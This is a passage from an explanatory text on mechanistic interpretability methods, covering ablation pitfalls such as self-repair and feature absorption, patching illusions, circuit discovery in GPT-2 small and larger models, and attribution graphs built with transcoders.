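In the OR network, B is active before anyone changes A. In a language model, later parts can also change their behaviour in response to an ablation. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) ablated the attention heads in GPT-2 small that normally supplied a name, and found that other heads, which they called backup heads, took over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often compensated. They also found that late MLP blocks normally lower the score of the model's top-ranked token. If an ablation weakens that token, these blocks may lower its score less, which hides part of the damage.

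Because of self-repair, the effect of ablating a head can differ from what the head contributes when the model runs normally, and researchers can easily confuse the two. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference directly through the residual stream, but ablating it lowers the final logit difference by only 0.5 because later parts of the model make up the other 1.5. The 0.5 is the correct total effect of the ablation, but it understates the head's normal contribution.

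Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied self-repair by ablating single heads in models of several families and sizes on ordinary training text. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect. Before the unembedding, the model rescales the residual stream according to its size, so if an ablation makes the vector smaller, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. This alone could restore up to 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, without any backup. Some of the rest came from small sets of neurons that counteracted the head's output less once the head was ablated.

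A weak ablation effect is therefore poor evidence against the use claim. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) finds that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. Ablating several candidates together helps, as it did with A and B, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons, but 30 neurons have more than a billion subsets.

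### When the label and the unit come apart

Ablating a learned feature can also fail to remove a concept because the dictionary has divided that concept among several features. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones, such as one for words beginning with a capital S and another for words beginning with a small s. Ablating one of these removes only part of the concept. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2025) describes a less obvious case, in which a feature seems to stand for words beginning with S but does not activate on a word such as "short", because a narrower feature for "short" has absorbed the first-letter information.

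The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose one direction represents "begins with S" and another, at right angles to it, represents the word "short", both of length 1. Two separate features, each with an activation of 1, rebuild the state for "short" exactly and add 2λ to the loss given earlier for Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs. A single feature whose direction is the sum of the two also rebuilds the state exactly, but its length is √2, so it adds only about 1.41λ. Because "short" always begins with S, the SAE can use the combined feature every time and leave the general "begins with S" feature off. A researcher who ablated the general feature would find no effect on "short" and might wrongly conclude that the model did not represent the first letter of that word.

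*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows that a similar failure can occur without one concept containing another. Bal built a small model with known features and counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary direction lay close to it, ignoring sign. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 recovered features had a match that never became active when the feature was present. In a poorly trained one, 17 of 22 did. Some of these matches pointed in almost exactly the right direction.

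The failure in the good SAE came from pairs of features that the model stored in opposite directions. Suppose feature A lies at +1 on a line and B at −1. An SAE feature that points along +1 matches both if the sign is ignored, but ReLU keeps it at zero whenever B is present, so ablating it then has exactly zero effect. Adding a negative multiple of the same direction still steers the model towards B, so ablating and steering the same feature can give opposite answers. Bal repeated the check on a published SAE for GPT-2 small with 83 hand-written concepts. The SAE recovered only seven, one of which had no effect, and seven is too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

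Labels based on activating texts can be incomplete for native neurons too. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps produce "John" both when the model names John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it names the writer of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap point out that the automatic description of when this neuron activates never mentions John. A researcher who tested the neuron only on prompts that fit its description could correctly claim that it has an effect and still misstate its content.

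### Directions that work only when patched

So far the danger has mostly been a missed effect or an incomplete label. Patching a direction can also produce exactly the expected change by a route that the model does not normally take. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain this with a network of three hidden units. In a version of their example, let $x$ be 1 on the Colosseum prompt and −1 on the Louvre prompt, and let

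$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output is 1 for the Colosseum and −1 for the Louvre. It does not depend on $h_1$, even though $h_1$ tracks the landmark perfectly. It would change sharply if $h_2$ changed, but $h_2$ is always zero, so the difference between the two outputs comes entirely from $h_3$.

Suppose we now patch only the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run. This adds (1, 1, 0) to the Louvre state (−1, 0, −1) and gives (0, 1, −1), so the output becomes $2 - 1 = 1$. The patch switches the answer completely without changing $h_3$. Patching only $h_1$ or only $h_2$ would leave the output at −1. The combination works because $h_1$ differs between the prompts and the patch carries that difference into $h_2$, which the network never uses on ordinary inputs.

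Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report a real case in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small. The risk is highest when researchers choose a direction by optimising the patching effect, because the search can select any direction that produces the effect, by whatever route. Researchers can check for the illusion by removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore and patching again. Here that removes $h_1$, and the effect vanishes.

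Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition is too broad. A model may represent a variable along a direction that later layers read only in part, and even an intuitively good explanation could then count as an illusion. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. A failed check may therefore not prove an illusion, but the objection doesn't change the three-unit example, where the effect claim is true and the use claim is false.

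### Random weights as a control

Comparing a unit with random neurons and random directions tests whether it stands out within a trained model. To test whether the unit reflects anything the model learned, researchers keep the transformer's architecture, set its weights to random numbers, train an SAE on the activations and score the SAE's features in the usual way.

Common aggregate scores often fail to distinguish features of trained networks from features of random ones, although some features of trained networks clearly arise from learned computation. Random layers may preserve structure already present in the text. A feature that picks out Portuguese in a random network, for example, would reflect the words in the input, not anything the network had learned to do with them. So a readable label supports at most a claim about what the unit tracks.

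Matching concepts to features needs a similar baseline. When Bal looked for the dictionary feature closest to each of the 83 concepts in GPT-2 small, a handful of features were the best match for dozens of unrelated concepts. Every concept has some nearest feature, and a researcher who tested only one concept might not notice that the same feature matched many others.

### Steering side effects

Changing a unit may have other effects besides the expected one. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measures these effects for 300 SAE features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's direction at the last token of many texts, including some where the feature was naturally inactive, and measured stability and collateral spread. Stability is how closely the change in the logits on each text lines up with the average change, ignoring sign.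 A stability of 1 means that the changes all lie along the same line. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than a small threshold, relative to the size of the effect on the logits.

Duan then asked whether properties of a feature known before steering, such as how close its direction is to those of other features, could predict these side effects. Duan used these properties to pick features likely to have few side effects and features likely to have many, then steered both groups on new texts.

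| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral, predicted clean | Collateral, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The predictions improved both stability and collateral spread in GPT-2 small, though the evidence for collateral spread was weaker after correction for multiple tests. They reliably improved only stability in Pythia-70M, and only collateral spread in the two larger models. The most informative property also differed between models, so a rule that works for one model can't be assumed to work for another.

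In the two larger models, even the features in the predicted-clean group had stability of only about 0.2. This fits Hoang and colleagues' finding that ablating one feature seldom moves the logits in a single consistent direction. But larger models are not necessarily less orderly, because Duan used the same numerical strength throughout, and the same change may be larger relative to some models' activations than others'. The four SAEs also differ in type.

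If steering a feature also changes dozens of other features, the change in the output may come through any of them. The experiment still shows that steering the feature affects the output, but it gives weaker support for a description such as "this feature controls Italy".

### What a well-controlled result establishes

A stronger experiment on the "Italy" unit would use two prompts that differ only in the landmark. The researcher would copy the unit's value from one run to the other and check both cities' logits to see whether the answer moved towards the right city. Copying the values of random units in the same way should have little effect. So should copying the "Italy" unit's value from other prompts about Italy, which change the wording but keep the content. Values from prompts about France should push the answer away from Rome. The pattern should hold on prompts that the researcher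 did not use to choose the unit. Yavuz adds that studies should report the starting logit difference and how many of the selected neurons are enough, because both affect how necessary or unique a group appears.

If the unit passed, one could reasonably conclude that, on such prompts and at that position, information about the country reaches the output partly through this unit, and state how much the unit contributes. Passing would support the content claim and a limited form of the use claim, because the model itself produces the replacement values. The support is stronger for a native neuron than for a direction that researchers found by optimisation, because the illusion described by Makelov and colleagues remains possible for such a direction. Passing would not settle whether the unit is also a good place to edit what the model knows.

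A positive result of this kind can be correct, but it can't rule out that the unit has other roles. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, raised this objection to Cammarata's essay in the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. His example is a neuron that recognises pointed objects and could also, in combination with a neuron for socks, form part of a harmful plan. Testing the neuron on pictures of pointed objects would correctly identify its ordinary role but not reveal the other one.

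## How is a circuit from input to output found and tested?

Changing one unit can show that it affects the model's answer, but not where its input comes from or which later parts use its output. A circuit study has to establish both, then show that the parts it names can together produce the behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) was the founding study of this kind in a language model. It examined GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

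### Indirect object identification

The model has to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong answer is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated these sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference across all sentences was 3.56.

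The corrupted prompt keeps the template but uses three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name occurs twice, so nothing in the prompt determines which name should come next. Patching between the two prompts therefore identifies the heads that deal with the repeated name.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues describe a circuit of 26 heads that does roughly this.

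| Class of head (number) | Active at | Attends to | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token (2) | "went" | The first "John" | A record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token (3) | The second "John" | The first "John" | Where the name occurred earlier |
| Induction (4) | The second "John" | "went" | The same signal, found through the previous token heads' record |
| S-inhibition (4) | "to" | The second "John" | A signal that steers the name movers away from "John" |
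| Name mover (3) | "to" | "Mary" | A higher score for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover (2) | "to" | "Mary" | A lower score for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover (8) | "to" | Varies | A name, mainly after someone has ablated the name movers |

### Path patching

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues needed to know which heads send information directly to which others. A head's attention weights depend on how well a query, computed at the current position, matches a key at each position it can attend to. The information the head copies from those positions is called the value. Another head could influence the query, the keys or the values.

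Path patching tests one sender and one receiver at a time:

1. Run the model on the original and the corrupted prompt, and store all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its corrupted activation and every other head held at its original one. Record what the receiver would now take in.
3. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver's input with the recorded one, let everything later respond, and measure the logit difference.

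Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks any route through a third head, so the sender's effect passes only through the residual stream and the MLP blocks.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. When they patched the path from each head to the logits, three heads caused large drops in the logit difference (the name movers) and two caused large increases (the negative name movers). They then patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. They found the duplicate token and induction heads by patching the paths into the values of those four heads, and the previous token heads by patching the paths into the keys of the induction heads.

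These experiments locate the heads but don't show what they do, so the researchers tested their roles separately. They passed the residual stream at a name through a name mover's weights and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95 per cent of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

They also tested whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the repeated name itself or its position. Patching in outputs from sentences that reversed only the name lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing only the position lowered it to −0.99, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. The heads' effect seems to depend more on the name's position than on the name itself.

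If GPT-2 small relies on repetition, as the account implies, repeating "Mary" as well should make it fail more often. Adding a sentence about the indirect object raised how often the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, while adding one about the subject lowered it to 0.4 per cent. This is good evidence because it doesn't depend on ablation, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

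The 26 heads are only part of the computation. The researchers left every MLP block running when they tested the heads, but ablating all the MLP blocks after the first layer left the model unable to do the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(S)$ be the average logit difference when the parts in $S$ run normally and everything else is ablated. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness as a distance:

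$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

Later papers more often give the share of the behaviour that the circuit recovers:

$$f(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

A share of 1 means that the circuit matches the model on this measure, and a share above 1 means that it overshoots.

A circuit is complete, in Wang's sense, if it goes on behaving like the model when both lose the same parts. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the following difference should be small:

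$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

A circuit is minimal if every part $v$ in it matters at least once some others are gone. For each $v$ there should be some subset $K$ of the remaining parts that makes this difference large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

An invented model has three heads. Head D detects the repeated name, and heads A and B can each copy the other name, but only if D works. With all three heads, the logit difference is 4. With D and A it is 3.6, with D and B it is 3, and with any other combination it is 0. A researcher who has overlooked B proposes the circuit {D, A}. Its distance from the model is 0.4 and its share of the model's logit difference is 3.6/4, or 90 per cent, so it looks faithful.

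| Heads removed from both ($K$) | Circuit | Full model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D and A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A exposes the missing head. The circuit stops working, but the model carries on with B.

Other papers use "completeness" for a simpler score. They ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the model running and compute the share $f(M \setminus C)$, for which 0 is best. In the example, ablating D and A leaves only B, which does nothing without D, so the score is a perfect 0 even though the circuit lacks B. A circuit can therefore pass one test and fail the other, so readers have to check which one a paper means.

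If the researcher adds B, it passes the minimality test, because removing B after A lowers performance by 3, even though removing B from the full set lowers it by only 0.4.

Wang and colleagues' circuit reached 87 per cent of the model's logit difference, falling 0.46 short of 3.56. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they could test completeness on only a sample of them. Random subsets and whole classes of head gave small gaps between circuit and model, but a search for the worst subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the model's full logit difference. In the minimality test, each head changed the score by at least 1 per cent of the model's logit difference for some choice of $K$.

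They also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. It came within 0.1 of the model, closer than the full circuit, so faithfulness alone would have favoured it. But testing random subsets of its heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues chose each receiver and interpreted each result by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the pruning with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph and works from the output back to the input. At each node it gives one incoming edge its corrupted activation and checks how far the next-token probabilities move away from the full model's. It removes the edge for good if

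$$D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, C \setminus \{\text{edge}\}) - D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, C) < \tau$$

Here $C$ is the circuit so far, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller and usually less faithful circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On indirect object identification, it missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference as its measure, because these heads lower the right answer's logit and removing them improves that measure. With KL divergence as the measure, it found them only at very small thresholds.

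ACDC runs the model about once for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, its attribution score is

$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v \text{LD}$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v \text{LD}$ is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the input of $v$, taken on the original prompt. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores, ignoring sign.

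Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that EAP recovered hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. On the third task, EAP's estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the real patching effects, so accurate estimates do not account for its advantage. Syed and colleagues therefore suggest using EAP to discard most edges and ACDC to check the rest.

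One source of error is a flat gradient. Suppose an edge carries $z$ and the output is $\min(z, 1)$, with $z = 3$ on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0. But at $z = 3$ a small change in $z$ doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted and the original prompt, a technique called integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, scores an edge as

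$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v \text{LD}\Big(e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big)$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts. They use $m = 5$.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced relevance patching (RelP), which keeps EAP's single backward pass but changes what it computes. The method treats attention weights, the normalisation scale and part of each nonlinearity as constants, and uses the resulting coefficient in place of the gradient. In the example, it would treat the output as $z$ times a constant one third.

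| Method | Estimated effect if the corrupted value is 0 | Estimated effect if the corrupted value is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real patching | −1 | 0 |
| EAP | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | −0.6 | 0 |
| RelP | −1 | −0.33 |

The example has no embeddings, so for EAP-IG the table blends the edge's own value instead. RelP gets the large change right but predicts an effect for the small change, which has none. The best estimate therefore depends on the model and the prompts.

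RelP has done well in real models. On 100 indirect object prompts in GPT-2 Large, RelP scores for MLP outputs had a correlation of 0.956 with actual patching, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution scores. That experiment scored components rather than edges, so it doesn't show that RelP finds better edge circuits.

Learned masks evaluate all the edges together, whereas the previous methods test one edge at a time. Each edge gets a number between 0 and 1 that sets the blend of its original and corrupted activations. Training pushes as many of these numbers as possible to 0 while keeping the circuit's output close to the full model's, and the researcher then rounds each number to 0 or 1. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports that this method exactly recovered the circuits in two small models compiled from known programs, and also presents a case study on the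 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama. According to *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025), the method needs extra memory and changes to the model's architecture.

The costs differ enormously. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which gives the following counts for one pair of prompts.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge | About 32,500 | None |
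| ACDC | Up to about 32,500 | None |
| EAP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | About five times EAP's | 5 |
| RelP | 2 | 1 |
| Learned mask | One or more per training step | One or more per training step |

Researchers usually average the scores over many pairs of prompts. An edge that raises the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the others gets an average score of zero, although it affects every prompt's result. EAP and RelP need only one pair, so a researcher can skip the averaging and find a circuit for a single prompt. But errors in the estimates then no longer average out, and the circuit may not apply to any other prompt.

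### Which method finds the best circuits?

Syed and colleagues judged EAP by how much its circuits overlapped with circuits that people had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues object that a circuit can share most of its components with a published one and still fail to reproduce the behaviour. On prompts like "The keys on the cabinet", where the verb must be plural, EAP's circuits recovered none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 edges. Many of the chosen heads had no incoming edges and so received no information about the prompt. EAP-IG avoided this failure, but on indirect object identification the share its circuits recovered levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

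To compare methods on equal terms, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark with a track for locating circuits. It covers indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question in four language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each method supplies circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the edges. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

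$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards parts that help with the task. CMD, the circuit-model distance, penalises any departure from the model, including doing better than it, so 0 is best. Some of the CMD results were:

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Object colours, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1-8B |
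|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | Not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | Not run |

EAP-IG did best on average over both scores. Real patching, which the methods that use less compute are meant to imitate, came first on GPT-2 small but did surprisingly badly on Qwen. In another model, trained to contain a known circuit, it ranked the true edges worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

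The benchmark gives little weight to small circuits. Sizes between 10 and 100 per cent of the edges make up nine tenths of the range in both integrals, whereas ACDC's circuit for the year task had about 0.2 per cent. ACDC was not among the benchmark's baselines, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares it with EAP-IG on a different task, at the size of ACDC's circuits. In models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79 to 99 per cent. The tasks and measures differ, so this doesn't overturn the benchmark's ranking, but that ranking alone is not enough to choose a method for finding small circuits. The scores also depend on how the analyst ablates the rest of the model.

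### A circuit for in-context learning

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, applied the approach to larger models and a more general ability. In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. Their prompts contain up to twelve sentences, each followed by a label with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The model must then label a new sentence. They studied three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, most closely Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads.

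In this account, about twenty heads in the middle layers store, at each label, the type of sentence that came before it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads attend to the labels whose stored type matches the new sentence and copy those labels. An earlier signal that some label has occurred twice activates the reader heads. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the score of the most recent label, and heads in the last six layers convert much of the reader heads' output into logits.

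Gao and Gao measure the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. This equals the logit difference when each label is one token. Ablating 20 readers together lowered the margin by 0.74, while ablating 20 random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. Ablating 24 brakes raised it by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads. They chose the readers and brakes using other prompts, so selection alone does not explain the effects.

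The researchers also accounted for the margin on single prompts by adding up what every head and MLP block wrote directly to it. On average, the sum was within 0.05 of the model's margin. However, this method attributes the result to whichever component wrote last. The layers containing most of the readers directly contributed an average of only 0.14 of a 0.68 margin. Yet when the researchers changed which answer the examples supported, patching just twenty readers accounted for about 60 per cent of the effect.

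For the faithfulness test, Gao and Gao kept a set of heads and replaced the output of every other head with its value on a similar prompt. They did this only at the final position, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them. Their reported differences give these margins for two kinds of label:

| Heads kept | Labels like "foo" | Labels like "zorp" |
|---|---|---|
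| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set, about as large as the 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao say that 79 heads kept about 60 per cent. In the figures above, the share was 49 per cent for one kind of label and 59 per cent for the other, both far higher than for random heads.

The circuit of 189 heads includes 110 that the researchers found when they used ordinary words as labels. It more than doubled the full model's margin, and they regard it as complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. By Wang's measure, it is less faithful than the smaller circuit. Its margin is 0.89 and 1.26 away from the model's, further than when no heads are kept. It overshoots because the late heads outside the circuit also lower the margin, on balance. The 189 heads are therefore enough to retrieve the label, but they leave out parts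 that the model uses to suppress its answer.

There is also no short list of essential heads. Ablating any one head lowered the margin by at most 0.14. Each head might still be necessary once others are gone, but Gao and Gao did not run Wang's minimality test, which would check this. The effects are small partly because no head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. A few stronger heads would not be enough either. With "zorp" labels, ablating seventeen of the twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89, and quadrupling the output of the other three restored only about half of that, so the seventeen evidently carry information that the three lack.

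The circuit for indirect objects uses 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18 per cent, and the larger circuit here uses 189 of 1,152, or 16 per cent. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the share has hardly changed while the number of heads to explain has grown sevenfold. Attribution methods can score the edges of a larger model with little compute, but someone still has to work out what the selected heads do. To handle this, Gao and Gao describe many of the heads as groups that read or write a common direction, which loses some of the head-by-head detail of the earlier circuit.

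## Should a circuit be built from learned features or from the model's own neurons?

Most of the circuits described so far have attention heads as their nodes. But one head can do many unrelated jobs, and a circuit made only of heads leaves the MLP blocks unexplained. Researchers get a finer account by using single units as nodes. They look for units they can interpret individually, then trace how those units produce the output together, which joins the two approaches. The units can be features learned by an SAE or a similar network, or they can be the model's own neurons.

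### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. An SAE's reconstruction and its error add up to the original activation, so replacing the activation with this sum doesn't change the model's computation. Each feature activation and each error then becomes a node. An error node stands for whatever the SAE missed at one place in the model. It may be essential to the behaviour, but a researcher can't say what it represents. The errors in these SAEs accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations.

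Marks and colleagues tested their method on subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the verb should be "does" to agree with "athlete". The corrupted prompt changes "athlete" to "athletes". They scored every node with integrated gradients, kept the highest-scoring ones and replaced the rest with their average values. Fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance. When they used what they called neurons instead of features, they needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half of the model's performance.

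These counts are biased towards features, because an error node counts as one node even though it is a whole vector. Marks and colleagues therefore also tested circuits without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage. But removing those for the residual stream as well severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance any circuit could reach, so the features alone were not enough to reproduce the behaviour.

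A circuit that reproduces the behaviour may also be too large for a person to read. To get one they could label by hand, the researchers raised the threshold until only 86 nodes remained. Some of the remaining features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb forms. Along a second route, features that detect the boundary of the relative clause help carry the same information to the end of the clause. This is a plausible account of how the model finds the right verb, but the 86 nodes recover only 21 per cent of the model's performance.

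### Transcoders and attribution graphs

SAE features describe the model's state at particular places, with MLP blocks between them. Because each block is nonlinear, the effect of one feature on a later one depends on what else is active. A transcoder avoids this difficulty by replacing the block with a large set of sparsely active features that predict the block's output from its input. Each feature has input weights, which determine when it is active, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream.

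Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the output of the MLP block at that layer and at every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

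Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) make circuits shorter. If a model keeps adding the same information over five layers, ordinary transcoders may need a chain of five features, while a CLT can use one.

Swapping every MLP block for the CLT's predictions gives a replacement model. With the largest CLT for an 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50 per cent of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded very easy predictions by keeping only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, a model that disagrees with the original on about half of these prompts is a poor substitute for it.

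To study one prompt, researchers build a local replacement model. They add each layer's reconstruction error back in and fix the attention weights and normalisation scale at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original exactly, but only because the added errors make up for whatever the features got wrong, so this match is no evidence that the features follow the same steps as the model.

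An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the errors and the candidate next tokens. The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined strength of all the linear routes between them. With attention and normalisation fixed, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. If a feature receives 3 from one node and 2 from another, the first supplies three fifths of its input. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the tracing stops there.

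The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features by hand.

With the attention weights fixed, the graph shows what information a head moved from one word to another, but not why the head attended where it did. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, the features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote their own initial, while "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by changing where the heads attend.

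### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could have memorised a direct link between the two cities, but the graph contains an intermediate step:

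1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capital cities.
3. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together raise the score of "Austin".

To test the middle step, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce that answer. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article about the study, describes a similar swap in which replacing the values for "antonym" with those for "synonym" made the model complete "the opposite of small is" with "little" instead of "large".

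Researchers run these interventions in the original model, so the results can contradict the graph, and sometimes they do. For the prompt "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found one route in Haiku that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the last digit came from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have changed the answer to 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the answer was 91.

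Ameisen and colleagues say their experiments were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. However, they usually reversed the sign of a feature's activation, a larger change than setting it to zero. They also held the attention weights fixed during the interventions, so the tests can't reveal effects that work through attention.

The Dallas example is also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced software for building such graphs for open-weight models, says the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

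### How a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism

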